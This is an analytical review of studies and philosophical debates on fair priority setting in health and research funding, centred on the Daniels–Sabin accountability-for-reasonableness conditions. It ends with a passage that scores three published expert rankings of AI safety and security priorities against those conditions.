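Studies of priority setting in health care show in more detail how decisions are made. Kapiriri and Martin studied a Ugandan hospital by interviewing 14 planners, 40 doctors and 16 nurses and reading the hospital's documents. The hospital had asked the government for 60 billion shillings for 2006–07 and received 25 billion.

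The managers' formula allocated half the money to drugs, 30 percent to sundries, and 10 percent each to laboratory reagents and X-rays. Each department's share was supposed to depend on its number of beds, emergencies and patients. Fair-minded people could accept these as relevant criteria. But staff in the children's department, which received almost 40 percent of the hospital's emergencies, said managers did not follow the formula. They thought surgical departments did better because those departments' leaders were good at lobbying.

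Managers announced their decisions in circulars and at poorly attended meetings, but did not give reasons. There was no formal appeals process, and nobody checked that decisions were made fairly. Someone who disagreed with a decision could go straight to the director.

Staff who had got what they wanted by lobbying tended to regard it as a legitimate part of the process, since anyone could lobby. Those who were bad at arguing their case wanted managers to follow the formula. Interviewing only the staff who had lobbied successfully would therefore have given a misleadingly favourable account. Kapiriri and Martin avoided this by interviewing staff at different levels, but they interviewed no patients.

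### Trying to meet the conditions in three African districts

A project funded by the European Union tried to put the four conditions into practice, rather than only audit against them. It ran in one mainly rural district in each of Kenya, Tanzania and Zambia. None of the three districts had met the conditions beforehand. Byskov, Marchal and colleagues (2014) report the results in *The accountability for reasonableness approach to guide priority setting in health systems*.

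In each district, three or four health managers worked with one or two researchers. They described how the district made decisions, compared that process with the four conditions, tried to improve it, and then repeated these steps. In 2010, the researchers interviewed 54 people and compared their answers with minutes and observation reports.

Kapiri Mposhi, in Zambia, made the most progress. Its health director stayed for the whole project and involved more hospital staff, clinic staff and community representatives in decisions. Managers used drama groups and community meetings to announce their decisions. Interviewees said people now appealed more often and managers sometimes changed their minds.

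Malindi, in Kenya, made the least progress. Violence followed the national election, the government split the health ministry in two, and the district medical officer changed three times. Clinics had suggestion boxes, but people hardly used them.

In Mbarali, Tanzania, managers translated the district's priorities from English into Kiswahili and posted them on notice boards in villages and clinics. They also created an appeals procedure for hospital staff. Some managers said that only one of ten health facilities that publicised the priorities received appeals from the community.

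Mbarali also shows the danger of relying on interviews. Managers there said they had responded to the relevance condition, introduced in 2008, by inviting representatives of women, young people and people with HIV to planning meetings, but the meeting records showed that they had not. The managers explained that they lacked the authority to invite new people and the money to pay them for attending. They visited villages instead and used what they learned in a later plan, but did not invite the representatives until late 2010. Without the records, the researchers might have dated the invitations two years too early.

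None of the three districts systematically told people the reasons for its decisions or the criteria behind them. This is discouraging, because researchers had spent several years helping the districts meet the conditions.

Byskov and colleagues avoid attributing any change in health services to the project. They had no comparison districts and little time. According to *Implementing accountability for reasonableness framework at district level in Tanzania*, full application of the standard in Mbarali began only in 2008, and the project was due to end in December 2010. Thirty-five of the 54 interviewees were also health team members, managers or administrators, and only eight came from charities or health boards, so many of the people who reported improvements had helped to make them.

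The nearest thing to evidence about whether losers accept a decision comes from Kapiri Mposhi. Some teams that sprayed insecticide against malaria had performed badly, and managers blamed unclear hiring rules. They wrote transparent criteria and asked outsiders to help oversee recruitment. Byskov and colleagues report that all applicants accepted the result and that the teams then worked better. This is encouraging, but it seems to be the managers' own account, and it concerns who got a job rather than which patients got care.

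### The English audit

Kieslich and Littlejohns (2015) knew of no study of whether organisations that met the conditions also looked legitimate to the people affected. In *Does accountability for reasonableness work?*, they planned one in England, where clinical commissioning groups, led by family doctors, paid for much of the health care in their areas.

One audit tool scores an organisation from one to five on each of eight values. Four, including transparency and accountability, concern process, and four, including cost-effectiveness and fairness, concern content. The plan was to score a random sample of groups using published documents, then interview patients, clinicians and members of the public to see whether they thought better of the groups with higher scores.

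The plan was sensible but had two weaknesses. The tool has no question about appeals, so even a perfect score would not show that a group met all four conditions. A correlation would also have been hard to interpret, because a well-funded group might find it easier both to explain its decisions and to keep people happy.

The audit's scores do not seem to have been published. Littlejohns, Kieslich and colleagues (2019) wrote in *Creating sustainable health care systems* that they were still applying the tool to a national sample. The government replaced the commissioning groups in 2022. Kieslich, Coultas and Littlejohns (2023) did publish an interview study, *How reforms hamper priority-setting in health care*, for which they spoke in 2017 and 2018 to 18 people connected with 12 groups in South London. Eleven were board members or staff, and seven worked for Healthwatch, the statutory body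 that represents patients.

The interviewees agreed that transparency was important, but several doubted the groups had achieved it. The groups put their minutes and strategies online, but the documents were long, full of jargon and vague about what was being decided. One Healthwatch manager compared the mass of information to "smoke and mirrors". Others said most of the budget was already committed, and that repeated reforms had left it unclear who was responsible for what.

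Interviewees also described plans that had failed. In one case, commissioners consulted the public on the principles for reorganising services, and the public agreed with those principles. When it became clear which services might change or close, protesters brought placards to meetings, politicians made speeches, and the plan collapsed. Kieslich and colleagues say that such plans met the standard criteria for fair priority setting, since they had good evidence behind them and the public had been consulted. They conclude that neither transparency nor a strong clinical case guarantees acceptance.

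That conclusion is right, but these cases are a poor test of the Daniels–Sabin standard. Evidence and consultation do not by themselves meet the four conditions, and Kieslich and colleagues do not show that residents could get clear reasons or appeal. They also heard about the protests mostly from people on the commissioners' side, and some protesters may have had good objections that nobody had answered. Kieslich and colleagues suggest that dropping the plans could count as a success because the commissioners responded to local people, but it would be a greater success if the commissioners had responded to the protesters' arguments and not just to their numbers.

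### Norwegian cancer doctors and the limits of acceptance

Acceptance seems more likely in Norway, which has a long tradition of open priority setting and where the law bases patients' rights to hospital treatment on published criteria. Since 2015 a national Decision Forum, made up of the chief executives of the four regional health authorities, has ruled on new treatments. In its early years it considered 25 cancer drugs for 40 uses and rejected 18 of the uses.

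For *Rationing cancer treatment* (2018), Feiring and Wang interviewed 12 experienced cancer doctors in 2015. All supported setting priorities by explicit criteria. One said that a drug costing two million kroner for each year of life gained might do less good than spending the same money on elderly people.

Many doctors felt differently when a patient was sitting in front of them. Some had tried to get round refusals by enrolling patients in clinical trials or telling them about private clinics. Doctors also worried that refusals damaged patients' trust in them and that richer patients would buy the drugs anyway.

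The doctors did not think the process was fair, so this may not count against the idea that people who agree on a process will accept its results. They said that the Forum did not listen to clinicians, kept some drug prices secret and allowed no appeals. A doctor who does not know a drug's price cannot check the main reason for refusing it, which is that it is too expensive. By the doctors' account, the Forum did not meet the conditions on publicity and appeals, and the standard does not predict that people will accept decisions made that way.

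Some of their objections would probably survive a better process. Several rejected the way the Forum used cost-effectiveness, or thought that drugs for dying patients should be handled differently altogether, and publishing the price would not change their minds. Feiring and Wang infer that some clinicians may refuse to accept limits however fair the process is. They cite a study of patients by Owen-Smith and colleagues, which found that people care about the content of a decision as well as the procedure. The inference is plausible, but it remains a guess because nobody in the Norwegian study had experienced a process that met all four conditions.

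The doctors were also not the main losers. They said patients were often angry, but Feiring and Wang did not interview patients. The 12 doctors they interviewed were specialists in breast and prostate cancer, speaking in the new system's first year, and may not represent Norwegian doctors in general.

Even a good survey of people who lost out would test only part of what Daniels and Sabin claim. They say that a fair process gives people sufficient reason to accept a decision. A patient could have sufficient reason to accept a refusal and still be furious about it. But organisations often adopt the standard because they hope it will reduce conflict, and for that purpose people's feelings matter.

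None of these studies provides good evidence on whether meeting the conditions produces this kind of acceptance. The claim is hard to test because few organisations have met all the conditions. A better study would compare organisations that give reasons and hear appeals with similar ones that do not, and would question the people they turned down.

There is also little evidence that decisions improve. Managers in Mbarali learned of needs that their earlier plan had neglected, and the Canadian committees Singer studied became more sensitive to differences between patients. Nobody has shown that either change improved health.

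### Why appeals and enforcement go missing

Organisations most often meet the parts of the standard that they can complete while making the decision. They look at evidence, use some criteria and publish the result. They are less likely to publish their reasons, and least likely to hear appeals or let anyone check the process. Some of this pattern may come from how researchers judge the conditions, since Romero and Quental's test for relevance was easy to pass. But appeals are missing too consistently for that to explain all of it.

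This is partly because appeals come after the exercise is over. Most of the countries that Tomlinson and colleagues reviewed treated priority setting as a one-off event. Once the workshop ended and the report came out, nobody had the job of answering complaints.

Uncertain budgets also discourage openness. Managers in Mbarali did not know how much money the ministry would send or when, so they feared complaints if they announced priorities and then could not pay for them. At the Ugandan hospital, managers rarely had money to move between departments, so complaining at meetings achieved nothing and people stopped coming.

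Giving reasons can be politically awkward too. At one of the workshops described in *What do District Health Planners in Tanzania think about improving priority setting*, a senior nurse asked how planners could explain leaving out a community's priority while an influential person was making promises. Leaders who get their way through private conversations have even less to gain from a formal appeals process.

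People who set priorities may also not think appeals matter much. Before their Zambian study, Kapiriri and colleagues asked people involved in health research priority setting to rate the items in their evaluation framework. Most rated almost everything "very important", but appeals were one of only three exceptions. The respondents were largely the people who would have had to answer appeals, and patients or rejected researchers might have rated appeals higher.

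Enforcement is usually missing because the people who run the process are also expected to police it. In all three African districts, the health managers took on this role by default. This worked fairly well in Kapiri Mposhi, where the director was committed and stayed, but broke down in Malindi, where the medical officers kept leaving. The law requires NICE to hear appeals, so they do not depend on one person's enthusiasm. NICE also has far more money and staff than a rural health district, so the law may not be the only reason its appeals process works.

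## Whether a fair procedure is enough

Several philosophers argue that even if an organisation met all four conditions, the people it turned down would still lack sufficient reason to accept its decisions, although they disagree about what is missing.

### What kind of fairness the procedure provides

The bioethicist Annette Rid asks how following the procedure is supposed to make a decision fair. Rid (2012), in *Faire Entscheidungsprozesse und Gerechtigkeit in der Gesundheitsversorgung*, restates in German the argument of *Justice and procedure*. She starts from Rawls's account of three ways in which a procedure can lead to a just result:

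- In pure procedural justice, there is no standard for the result apart from the procedure. Whoever wins at roulette deserves the winnings if nobody rigged the wheel.
- In perfect procedural justice, there is an independent standard and a procedure that always meets it. If a cake should go out in equal slices, the person who cuts it can take the smallest, which gives her a reason to cut evenly.
- In imperfect procedural justice, there is an independent standard but no infallible procedure. Courts should convict only the guilty, and sometimes they convict the innocent.

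Rid argues that accountability for reasonableness fits none of these. It differs from roulette because the relevance condition excludes some reasons, and because Daniels never gives up his principle of fair equality of opportunity. That principle requires a society to protect people's health because illness narrows the range of lives open to them.

The cake and the trial each have one right result. In priority setting, only the relevance condition could identify a right result, and Rid finds it too unclear to do so. She discusses three definitions of relevant reasons in Daniels's 2008 book *Just Health*. The first is circular, since relevant reasons are those that fair-minded people accept, and fair-minded people are those who accept only relevant reasons. The second describes fair-minded people as seeking terms of cooperation that everyone can accept. But this is true of reasonable people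 generally, and Daniels proposed a procedure because reasonable people disagree. Under the third, relevant reasons are those that bear on meeting health needs fairly. If "fairly" means in line with equality of opportunity, this definition is as vague as that principle, which Daniels found too vague to settle real cases.

Rid proposes treating the relevance condition as a threshold. It rules out decisions that violate equality of opportunity, such as those that discriminate by race or sex. Many options pass, all of them equally just, and decision-makers use the procedure to choose among them. She calls this "constrained pure procedural justice".

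In *Just health*, a 2009 set of replies that shares its title with the book, Daniels did not dispute this interpretation and thought the book's later chapters should already have made it clear. Under this interpretation, however, the fairness of a decision depends on the threshold as well as the procedure, so an assessor who has checked only that a panel published its reasons and heard appeals cannot yet call the result fair.

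Rid also thinks the procedure needs additions. She would require consistency, because an insurer might otherwise pay for a last-chance cancer treatment in the first half of the year and refuse it in the second, giving a respectable reason each time. She would also require impartiality, because a conflict of interest can sway a choice between equally just options. She wants organisations to actively inform people about decisions and to involve the public, whereas Daniels values public involvement only for its effect on deliberation. She also asks for a definite voting rule.

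Daniels replied to the last point that he does not expect everyone to agree, so a panel may have to vote, and that the choice between a simple majority and a larger one is a detail that depends on the institution. But the voting rule matters more than he allows when there are more than two options. Suppose nine panel members rank three research topics as follows.

| Members | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
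|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 3 | C | B | A |
| 2 | B | C | A |

If the topic with the most first choices wins, the panel chooses A. If the top two go to a run-off, C beats A by five votes to four. If the panel compares the topics in pairs, B wins, beating A by five to four and C by six to three. A chair who knew the members' views could decide the winner by choosing the rule, so the panel should fix the rule before anyone votes.

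### Whether the relevance condition asks too little

Rid's threshold rules out the worst decisions but leaves many others open. Badano objects that the relevance condition gives decision makers too much freedom in choosing among them, and he adapts two arguments from Rawls to explain why.

The argument against adding up benefits has three premises:

1. It is unfair to make someone give up something important just because smaller benefits to many other people add up to more.
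2. Cost-effectiveness analysis can require this, because it looks for the largest total of QALYs whoever receives them.
3. The relevance condition cannot keep cost-effectiveness within strict limits, because cost-effectiveness is plainly relevant to getting value for money.

If all three are true, an organisation can meet the relevance condition and still treat people unfairly. Badano's example is NICE, which Daniels often presents as a success. According to Badano, NICE considers factors such as disease severity only when a treatment is not cost-effective enough to be approved without them.

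A defender of cost-effectiveness could reject the second premise, that cost-effectiveness is unfair, by saying that it counts everyone equally. Badano answers that a person can also count each of her own interests equally and trade one off against another, because they all belong to her. Treating different people's interests this way ignores that one person bears the loss while others enjoy the gain.

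He would replace the relevance condition with a "full acceptability condition", under which decision makers look for reasons that every reasonable person could accept. Since any decision disappoints someone, they compare the people affected in pairs and ask who has the stronger individual claim. A woman who will die without treatment has a stronger claim than any one person with a cold, however many people have colds.

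The best defence of Daniels is that Badano still faces the original problem. Badano notes that some philosophers who share his approach would return to adding up benefits when a large group has claims that are weaker than a small group's but still serious. Somebody then has to decide how serious the weaker claims must be. Fair-minded people will disagree about that, which is why Daniels wanted a procedure.

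Research raises a further difficulty that Badano does not discuss. Suppose a study has a one in ten chance of leading to a treatment that would save 100 of the million people at risk of a disease. Before the study, each of the million has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being saved by it, and so only a tiny claim. Yet each of the 100 people it might save has a life at stake. Comparing individual claims therefore gives very different results depending on whether a funder considers each person's chance of being saved or what is at stake for the people who might be saved.

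Badano also argues that decision makers who accept a long list of relevant criteria, but have no rule for weighing them, have to rely on intuition. They cannot fully explain why one balance seems right and another does not. A panel can therefore give in to strong pressure from drug companies, patient groups or politicians and present the result as its own considered judgement.

This is close to what happened in Britain in 2005 with Herceptin, which the NHS already used for advanced breast cancer. Early results suggested that it also helped at an earlier stage, newspapers attacked the red tape, and campaigners took a petition to Downing Street. Local health bodies had to decide whether to pay for the drug before regulators could assess its safety for these patients or NICE could assess its value. The Health Secretary, Patricia Hewitt, said she wanted it widely used and met staff from one body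 that was refusing to pay. That body later reversed its decision.

Badano accepts that publicity and appeals would have helped, since no health body would admit to buying a drug to please a minister. But the health body could have said that the severity of the disease outweighed the thin evidence, and nobody could have proved that this was not its real reason.

Rid's consistency requirement is a partial remedy. A health body that gave severity so much weight for Herceptin would have to do the same for the next drug with equally thin evidence and no newspaper campaign. Outsiders cannot check the intuition behind that weight, but they can check whether the body applied it consistently or changed it under public pressure.

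### Whether the conditions can make a decision legitimate

Rid also cites Friedman's *Beyond Accountability for Reasonableness* (2008) and Lauridsen and Lippert-Rasmussen's *Legitimate Allocation of Public Healthcare* (2009) among the papers that find the conditions too indeterminate. Both are mainly about legitimacy.

Friedman argues that the four conditions cannot give the people who lose out a reason to abide by the decision. Roughly, the argument is that losers have such a reason only if the decision makers addressed the real disagreement, and the relevance condition lets them avoid part of it by disallowing certain kinds of reason in advance. Some people therefore lose without anyone having addressed what they believe. Friedman would involve the public at every stage and allow reasons of all kinds, judging each by its consistency, plausibility and explanatory power.

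Suppose a woman at a public meeting opposes embryo research on religious grounds. Friedman would have the panel argue with her about whether her view is plausible. Daniels and Sabin would not let the panel base its decision on her religion, because a patient who does not share it could not be expected to accept that reason.

These positions differ less than they seem to. The relevance condition limits the reasons a panel can use to make its decision, but not what people may say to it, so the panel can still listen to the woman and answer her. Friedman is right that a proper answer requires a moral argument, and that following a procedure is no substitute for making one. But the limit also protects patients who don't share the woman's faith, because if the panel adopted her view, a patient waiting for a treatment would lose out because of a religious belief that the patient doesn't hold.

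Friedman also wants the relevance condition to admit more reasons, while Badano wants it to admit fewer. A panel could satisfy much of both proposals by hearing every reason but basing its decisions on a short list.

Lauridsen and Lippert-Rasmussen likewise conclude that legitimate allocation requires more than meeting these conditions. An account of who has the right to decide seems to be missing. Suppose a ministry's panel and a foundation's panel both meet all four conditions and send a research council opposite rankings of the same topics. The council cannot tell from the conditions which panel it ought to follow, because they cover only how each panel should have worked.

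Badano (2018) offers a reply in *Substance in procedures for healthcare resource allocation*, where he defends Daniels against another critic, William Smith. Smith pointed out that the Obama administration got the Affordable Care Act through Congress by fudging controversial issues, and that Americans still had to obey the law. He concluded that legitimacy cannot depend on open deliberation. Badano answers that Daniels and Sabin's requirements were meant for unelected administrators, not elected politicians. They cover only the questions that remain once politicians and general principles of justice have settled the larger ones, such as whether everyone should have access to health care.

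Accountability for reasonableness works well for NICE, which gets its right to decide from the law and needs the four conditions to exercise that right properly. A private foundation has no such mandate. Meeting the conditions makes its power less objectionable but does not explain why it should have so much power.

### A fair process that neglects the worst-off

An invented case helps show how much these objections matter. A national research council funds ten projects a year at £1 million each. It ranks proposals by the QALYs they are expected to produce, and counts gains to the most severely ill one and a half times, a weight it chose after consulting the public. About 2,000 people in a poor and remote region have an inherited disease that kills most of them before age 30. The best project on their disease is expected to yield 300 QALYs, which the weight raises to 450. The tenth-ranked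 project usually scores about 500, and most funded projects concern common conditions such as back pain and migraine.

The council publishes every score and explains its reasons. A representative of the patients argues for a higher weight and loses. She appeals, and an independent panel finds no mistake. An outside auditor confirms that the council followed its own process. After ten years the council has funded 100 projects, none of them on this disease.

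Each refusal looks defensible on its own. The council used reasons that fair-minded people could accept as relevant, and it gave severity some extra weight, though no accepted principle determines how much is enough.

Ten years without any research funding for a group of dying patients is harder to defend. On Rid's interpretation, the question is whether the council has fallen below the threshold set by equality of opportunity. Badano takes that principle to rule out a health system that completely neglects patients with mental illness, for example, and a research programme that completely neglects a group of dying patients looks like a similar failure. If so, the council has violated a principle of justice, not any of the four conditions. Nobody would notice the failure without looking at all ten years together, because each appeal concerns one year's ranking. Requiring consistency would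 not prevent it, since the council neglected these patients by applying the same rule every time.

The council would more readily fail Badano's full acceptability condition, because someone dying at 25 has a stronger claim than anyone with back pain. But if the winning projects were about equally deadly diseases, the patients' individual claims would be no stronger than anyone else's, and Badano's method would probably favour the larger group. Greater public involvement might not help the patients either, because 2,000 people are easy to outvote.

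The case shows that the four conditions are not sufficient for fairness, though they may still be enough for legitimacy in any one year. Daniels and Sabin can accept this, since they already hold that a fair process must meet more general requirements of justice. But an organisation that adopts the four conditions as a checklist will probably leave those requirements out.

The council could add one by reserving one of its ten places for people who are very badly off and have received little research. Replacing the tenth-best project with the one on the inherited disease would lose about 200 expected QALYs a year. If the council publishes that figure, people can argue about whether the reserved place is worth that loss.

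### *Open and Inclusive*

The World Bank's report *Open and Inclusive* (2023), on how countries raise, pool and spend money to give everyone health coverage, keeps most of the Daniels–Sabin conditions and adds several of the things Rid found missing. In *Précis of Open and Inclusive*, three of the report's seven authors, Voorhoeve, Dale and Gopinathan (2025), say its main lesson is that procedural fairness matters alongside the fairness of the results.

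The report sets out three principles. Equality requires that everyone have equal consideration, equal access to information, and an equal opportunity to speak and to influence the decision. Impartiality rules out decisions that serve the decision maker's own interests. Consistency over time means that the decision procedure should not keep changing or give way to special interests. The report then gives seven practical criteria in three groups.

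| Group | Criteria | Closest Daniels–Sabin condition |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Reason-giving, transparency, accurate and complete information | Publicity, although it does not mention accuracy |
| Voice | Inclusiveness, participation | None |
| Oversight | Revisability, enforcement | Revision and appeals, enforcement |

The relevance condition has no exact counterpart, although impartiality does some of the same work.

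In *Response to critics of Open and inclusive*, Voorhoeve, Dale and Gopinathan (2025) answer criticisms of the framework from several sides. The philosopher Dan Hausman argued that a fair process matters only if it leads to fairer results, or if principles of fairness leave the choice open. Voorhoeve and his colleagues reply that people are owed a justification even when officials have already found the fairest option, because the public may not know why it is fair or may suspect that it favours some group.

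Their example is a 2017 law in Ukraine that created a tax-funded package of health care for the whole population. They think it was arguably fairer than either the existing system or the main alternative, an insurance scheme funded from wages. But the reformers were in a hurry and consulted few people outside their circle. Yuriy Dzhygyr, who advised the health minister at the time, now believes that ignoring the opponents led to much more resentment. That is one insider's opinion, and some of the resistance would surely have come anyway. Still, the case illustrates how a good result can be vulnerable if people feel it was forced on them.

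Hausman's objection still has some force, because the research council in the earlier example could satisfy all seven criteria and yet neglect the same patients. Voorhoeve and his co-authors accept this limit, since they intend their framework to complement principles about who should get what.

Rajan and Rouffy-Ly (2024), in *Procedural fairness to recalibrate the power imbalance in health decision-making*, argue that fair processes should above all correct inequalities of power. They treat voice as the most important of the three groups, and doubt that consistency is needed once a process is equal and impartial. Voorhoeve and colleagues disagree on both points. They argue that an open and impartial panel could keep changing its mind about which reasonable criteria to use, and so treat similar cases differently. They also think that no ranking of the three groups holds in general. A poor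 country may be able to publish its budget long before it can afford proper public consultation, and some technical decisions need little public participation if the public has helped to choose the aims.

They concede John Kinuthia's complaint that the report does not say how to decide when discussion fails to produce agreement. They mention one possibility, a majority vote with published reasons for the decision and the dissent. The example of the nine panel members suggests that even this rule is too vague when there are three or more options.

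Sara Bennett and Maria Merritt applied the three principles to PEPFAR, the American programme against HIV abroad, and found that the people most affected had too little say. Voorhoeve and his co-authors agree that these people should receive reasons and a hearing, but are not convinced that they are entitled to equal influence. They compare them to university students, who deserve an explanation of policies that affect them and a chance to respond, but not necessarily as much influence as permanent staff. A foundation whose research affects people all over the world is in much the same position as PEPFAR. It would be hard to justify withholding its reasons from those people, but even harder to show that each of them should have an equal vote on its grants.

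### The WHO guidance on research priorities

*Open and Inclusive* leaves principles about results to others. The World Health Organization's guidance on the ethics of health research priority-setting, which WHO (2025) launched at a webinar on 23 June, puts them beside the procedure. According to Millum and colleagues, writing in WHO's *Bulletin* in June 2026, it has four principles:

- **Optimize social value.** Research should improve well-being and reduce inequity as much as possible. Decision makers compare options by their chance of success, their likely benefits and the effect of those benefits on equity.
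- **Respect special obligations.** Priorities should fit the duties of whoever funds or does the research, such as a government's duties to its residents and to other countries.
- **Assess risks.** Decision makers should assess, minimise and justify foreseeable harms to those who will not benefit. These include harms to laboratory animals, damage to the environment, and the dangers of dual-use research, meaning research that people could also use to do harm.
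- **Follow fair procedures.** The process that applies the other three principles should be accountable, transparent and inclusive, with particular attention to disadvantaged groups.

Under this guidance, the research council could not defend itself just by pointing to its process. Someone could ask why a programme meant to reduce inequity had done nothing for such badly off patients in ten years. The council might still have an answer, because WHO does not specify how to weigh equity against total benefit. Where its principles conflict, it asks decision makers to make trade-offs they can justify. This brings back the disagreement Daniels started from, but the council now has to discuss the neglected patients openly.

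The principle about risks is the clearest addition to the Daniels–Sabin standard. An insurer that refuses a treatment may harm the patient but rarely endangers anyone else, whereas a study of how a virus spreads could endanger people far from the laboratory. A panel that scores only benefits can rank such a study first without discussing that danger.

WHO wants funders to set priorities explicitly and ethically, but it does not prescribe a method, and accepts that the best one depends on their time, money and staff. It says the effort should be proportional to the stakes. Suppose a citizens' meeting costs £100,000. That would be clearly excessive for a programme with a budget of £200,000, since it would consume half the money. For a programme of £50 million, the meeting would pay for itself if it made the research 0.2 percent more valuable.

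However, a £50,000 study that might help someone make a pathogen more dangerous deserves much more scrutiny than its budget alone would justify. The rule also should not excuse secrecy, because a small funder that cannot afford a citizens' meeting can still write a page explaining its choices.

Millum and colleagues present the guidance as a response to shrinking research budgets and argue that using the remaining money wisely is as important as asking for more. Millum was a consultant to WHO and one of his co-authors works there, so they are hardly neutral. They report no funder that has changed its spending because of the guidance.

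GloPID-R's *WHO Releases New Guidance on the Ethics of Health Research Priority Setting* (2025) explains that the guidance comes with a casebook of real cases and fictional scenarios based on real situations. The scenarios include recommendations for applying the principles, and WHO does not present the real cases as perfect examples. One real case describes how researchers set priorities for long COVID during the pandemic. Its author is the scientific director of GloPID-R, a network of research funders that contributed to both the long COVID work and the guidance. People who took part can explain why they made their choices, but their accounts are not independent evaluations.

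### Carrying the WHO criteria into climate research

Even good general principles may need adjusting for a new subject. Pratt, van der Graaf and Samuel (2026), in *WHO's criteria for ethical health research priority-setting*, asked whether funders should use the four principles to choose between studies of climate change and health. These studies fall into three types. Impact studies cover how climate change harms health, adaptation studies cover how to protect people from it, and mitigation studies include research on how hospitals and other health services can reduce their emissions.

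Pratt and her co-authors began by looking for signs of unfairness in current funding. One review found that about 79 percent of studies from 2013 to 2019 focused on high-income and upper-middle-income countries. Of 15,963 studies, 13,380 were about impacts, compared with 1,660 on mitigation and 1,189 on adaptation. Institutions in western Europe and the United States received 78 percent of research money for climate issues in Africa, while African institutions received 14.5 percent. Pratt and her co-authors also suspected that funders preferred high-technology solutions to simpler or structural ones. They admit that the evidence on funding is limited.

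They then asked whether each principle would help to correct these patterns, and found that most of them needed more detail.

Social value caused the most difficulty. WHO counts benefits to the environment, but does not say how much weight to give them compared with direct benefits to health, or how much weight to give people in the distant future. Mitigation studies will rank low if environmental benefits count for little, but will nearly always rank above other studies if people in the distant future count as much as people now, because the studies could help so many more people. Pratt and her co-authors recommend giving environmental benefits and future people substantial weight, but perhaps not equal weight.

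This advice is less of a compromise than it sounds. Suppose an adaptation study would help a million people soon, while a mitigation study would help 100,000 people soon and 20 million in the distant future, all by the same amount. The mitigation study is worth more if each future person counts for more than 4.5 percent of a present one. At 10 percent, it is worth more than twice as much as the adaptation study. A funder therefore needs to choose a number and show how the comparison changes if that number is wrong. *An ethical basis for research into health and climate change* (Wright and Littler, 2026) points out that economic models that discount the future already contain value judgements of this kind, often unstated.

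Pratt and colleagues would replace equity with "climate justice". Funders would favour research that reduces the unequal risks of climate change and would give some priority to studying its structural causes. They would also value mitigation studies more highly in rich countries than in poor ones, because rich countries did most to cause the problem and should bear more of the burden of solving it. Their responsibility also gives their governments a special obligation to fund research for the people most at risk.

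They want people from low- and middle-income countries to sit on grant panels as decision makers and to help choose the panels' rules. They also want future generations represented, which in practice means asking someone to imagine their point of view. But they acknowledge that a fair panel could still choose projects with less social value, or repeat the existing patterns. Even a fair panel can choose only among the proposals it receives, and institutions in rich countries have more help writing them.

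Only the principle about risks needed no further detail. It would already count against high-technology projects that use a lot of energy and in favour of simpler ones, such as providing free drinking water during heatwaves.

Pratt and her co-authors argue from principles and published figures, and they did not test the criteria on a real grant round. They also identified patterns they considered unfair, then recommended weights and definitions partly because these would counteract them. A scientist who studies health impacts could reasonably suspect that they had decided the answer first. They do offer independent arguments for most of their choices, especially the argument that countries should help repair harm they have caused. A funder that adapts the WHO principles to another field should likewise defend its weights before it knows which projects they favour.

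## Checking three expert rankings of AI safety and security priorities

Between May 2025 and July 2026, three teams published expert rankings to help people decide which AI problems deserve money and attention. One ranks research areas, another security projects and the third risks. Nobody seems to have published an assessment of them against the Daniels–Sabin standard, so the verdicts below are original. They are based on what the teams published, and another assessor could reasonably be stricter or more lenient.

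None of the three teams awards grants, but each wants funders or governments to use its results. The team that ranked research areas goes furthest, suggesting that the US Congress and agencies such as the National Science Foundation consider funding the top-ranked areas. The lack of an appeals process is a smaller failing for these teams than it would be for a body that awards grants, unless funders follow the rankings closely.

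### How the teams made the rankings

O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, ranked areas of technical research for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. They divided the field into 105 areas in 20 categories and invited 515 specialists, of whom 53 replied. Respondents picked one or more categories that matched their expertise. For each area in those categories, they said how far they agreed with two statements, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree):

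- **Importance:** solving the area's main problems and using the solutions would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, meaning more than 100 deaths or more than $10 billion in economic impact.
- **Tractability:** about $10 million of extra investment over the next two years would lead to significant, measurable progress.

The team multiplied the two averages to get a "promise score" out of 25. Research on forecasting which new abilities will appear as AI models grow came first, with a score of 21.25 (5 × 4.25).

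*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) ranks projects for protecting AI systems and for coping with attacks that use them. Most of its lead authors work for RAND, a research organisation, or Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI systems. The researchers interviewed five experts and drew up a list of 60 possible projects. Fourteen people then attended a workshop, seven from industry, four from government and three from civil society. They suggested more projects, and the researchers merged duplicates, leaving 68. Each participant scored the projects for importance from 1 to 5.

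Seven other experts estimated how much effort each project would take, and two researchers counted the existing efforts to do the same thing. The team combined these figures in a formula:

cost-effectiveness = average importance ÷ (average effort × (existing efforts + 1))

The "+ 1" stands for the new project, which would share the credit with those already under way. The team took the ten projects that scored highest on importance and the ten that scored highest on cost-effectiveness, merged a few, and arrived at 18 priority areas.

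*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used the Delphi method to rank risks. Between September and November 2025, 272 experts from 37 countries considered 24 risks over three rounds. For each risk they knew about, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was in the next five years. They did this once assuming that governments and companies would carry on as usual, and again assuming that they would take practical, cost-effective precautions.

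The experts estimated that 18 of the 24 risks each had at least a 10 percent chance of causing catastrophic harm if things carried on as usual. The five risks with the highest average severity ratings were AI systems with dangerous capabilities, competition between developers, AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks, concentration of power, and false information. Their averages ranged only from 3.44 to 3.49 on a five-point scale, so the order among them means very little.

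| | O'Brien and colleagues | Gekker and colleagues | Saeri and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What they ranked | 105 research areas | 68 security projects | 24 risks |
| Who scored | 53 specialists, with 3 to 16 ratings for each ranked area | 14 people for importance, 7 others for effort | 272 experts, with 34 to 163 for each risk |
| Publicity | Mostly met, but with reasons for only a few areas | Partly met, with scores for only 20 projects | Met |
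| Relevance | Partly met: sensible criteria, but people mostly rated their own fields | Partly met: sensible criteria, but a firm with a commercial interest helped to design the method | Met for comparing risks, but not enough for choosing research |
| Revision and appeals | Not met, though the team invites feedback | Not met, though the team calls the agenda a "living" draft | Not met: panellists could revise their scores, but outsiders cannot appeal |
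| Enforcement | Not met | Partly met, through independent review before publication | Not met, though open data let outsiders check the results |

### What an outsider can find out

A researcher whose topic scored poorly in the survey can find out a lot about how it was rated. O'Brien and colleagues publish the exact wording of the questions, a description of every area, and the average scores with the number of people behind each. They also name the 29 areas they left out of the ranking because two or fewer people had rated them on one of the questions.

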